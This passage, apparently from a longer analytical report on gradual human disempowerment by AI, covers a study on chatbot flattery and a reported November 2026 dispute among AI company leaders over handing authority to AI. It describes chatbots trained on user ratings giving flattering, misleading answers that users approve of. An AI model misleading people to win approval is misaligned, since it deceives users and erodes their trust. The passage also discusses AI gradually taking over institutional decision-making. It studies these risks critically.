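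Users also gave those conversations more approval than average. This is direct but limited support for the fourth step in the theory of gradual disempowerment. If a company trains its chatbot to earn good ratings, and people like being told they are right, the company may end up rewarding answers that mislead them. Competition would not correct this, because customers might prefer the more flattering product.

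The study provides much less evidence about power over institutions. A person who lets a chatbot write a love letter has not lost control over the government. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection through work, where teams of people and AI could outcompete people working alone even if the results no longer reflected what the people valued. Conversations on a consumer app cannot show whether this is happening.

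### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of the largest AI companies argued in public about whether people should hand over decisions to AI. Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Axios, 25 November) that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. The argument is that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing to let it decide becomes irrational or even unethical.

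This turns the second premise of the trajectory argument, that people hand over tasks to better machines, into a recommendation. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that expecting a handover was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcomed it.

Rival executives objected. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written three days earlier that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, also argued that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity and "not to robots, not to agents".

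The Axios report also included earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February he said that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" people would want to turn decisions over to AI. In 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead research and give orders to human scientists. But he also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

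Amodei rejected the report the same day, calling it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes his reply. He wrote that supporters of autocracy have claimed for thousands of years that it produces better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubted this, but thought people should reject autocracy even if the claim were true, because legitimacy and self-determination matter more than efficiency. He wrote that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI".

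If he is right, the fact that a machine governs better than people would not justify letting it govern. That answers the employees' reported view, but it does not refute the trajectory argument, which is about what people will do, and many countries have become autocracies despite excellent arguments against autocracy.

Amodei distinguished governing from specific tasks. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei thought letting AI drive cars, design cancer drugs or write software was clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. Amodei also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. All of these executives sell AI,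 and Anthropic had gone public only a week before, so each had a commercial reason to sound reassuring.

Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, observes that the industry finds it increasingly hard to separate machines that govern people from machines that do more of people's work and decision-making. In a welfare ministry, for example, AI might forecast the cost of a new benefit, draft the regulations, decide the claims and recommend answers to appeals. Each is a specific task, and an elected minister would still sign the final documents. But together these tasks make up most of the ministry's work, and a minister who could not follow the AI's reasoning would have little basis for refusing to sign.

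The same difficulty arises inside Anthropic. According to The Straits Times, Amodei acknowledged that "we may want limits" on AI that builds its own successors, but did not say where they should be. The company had disclosed in its filing for the stock market listing that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to its codebase in September.
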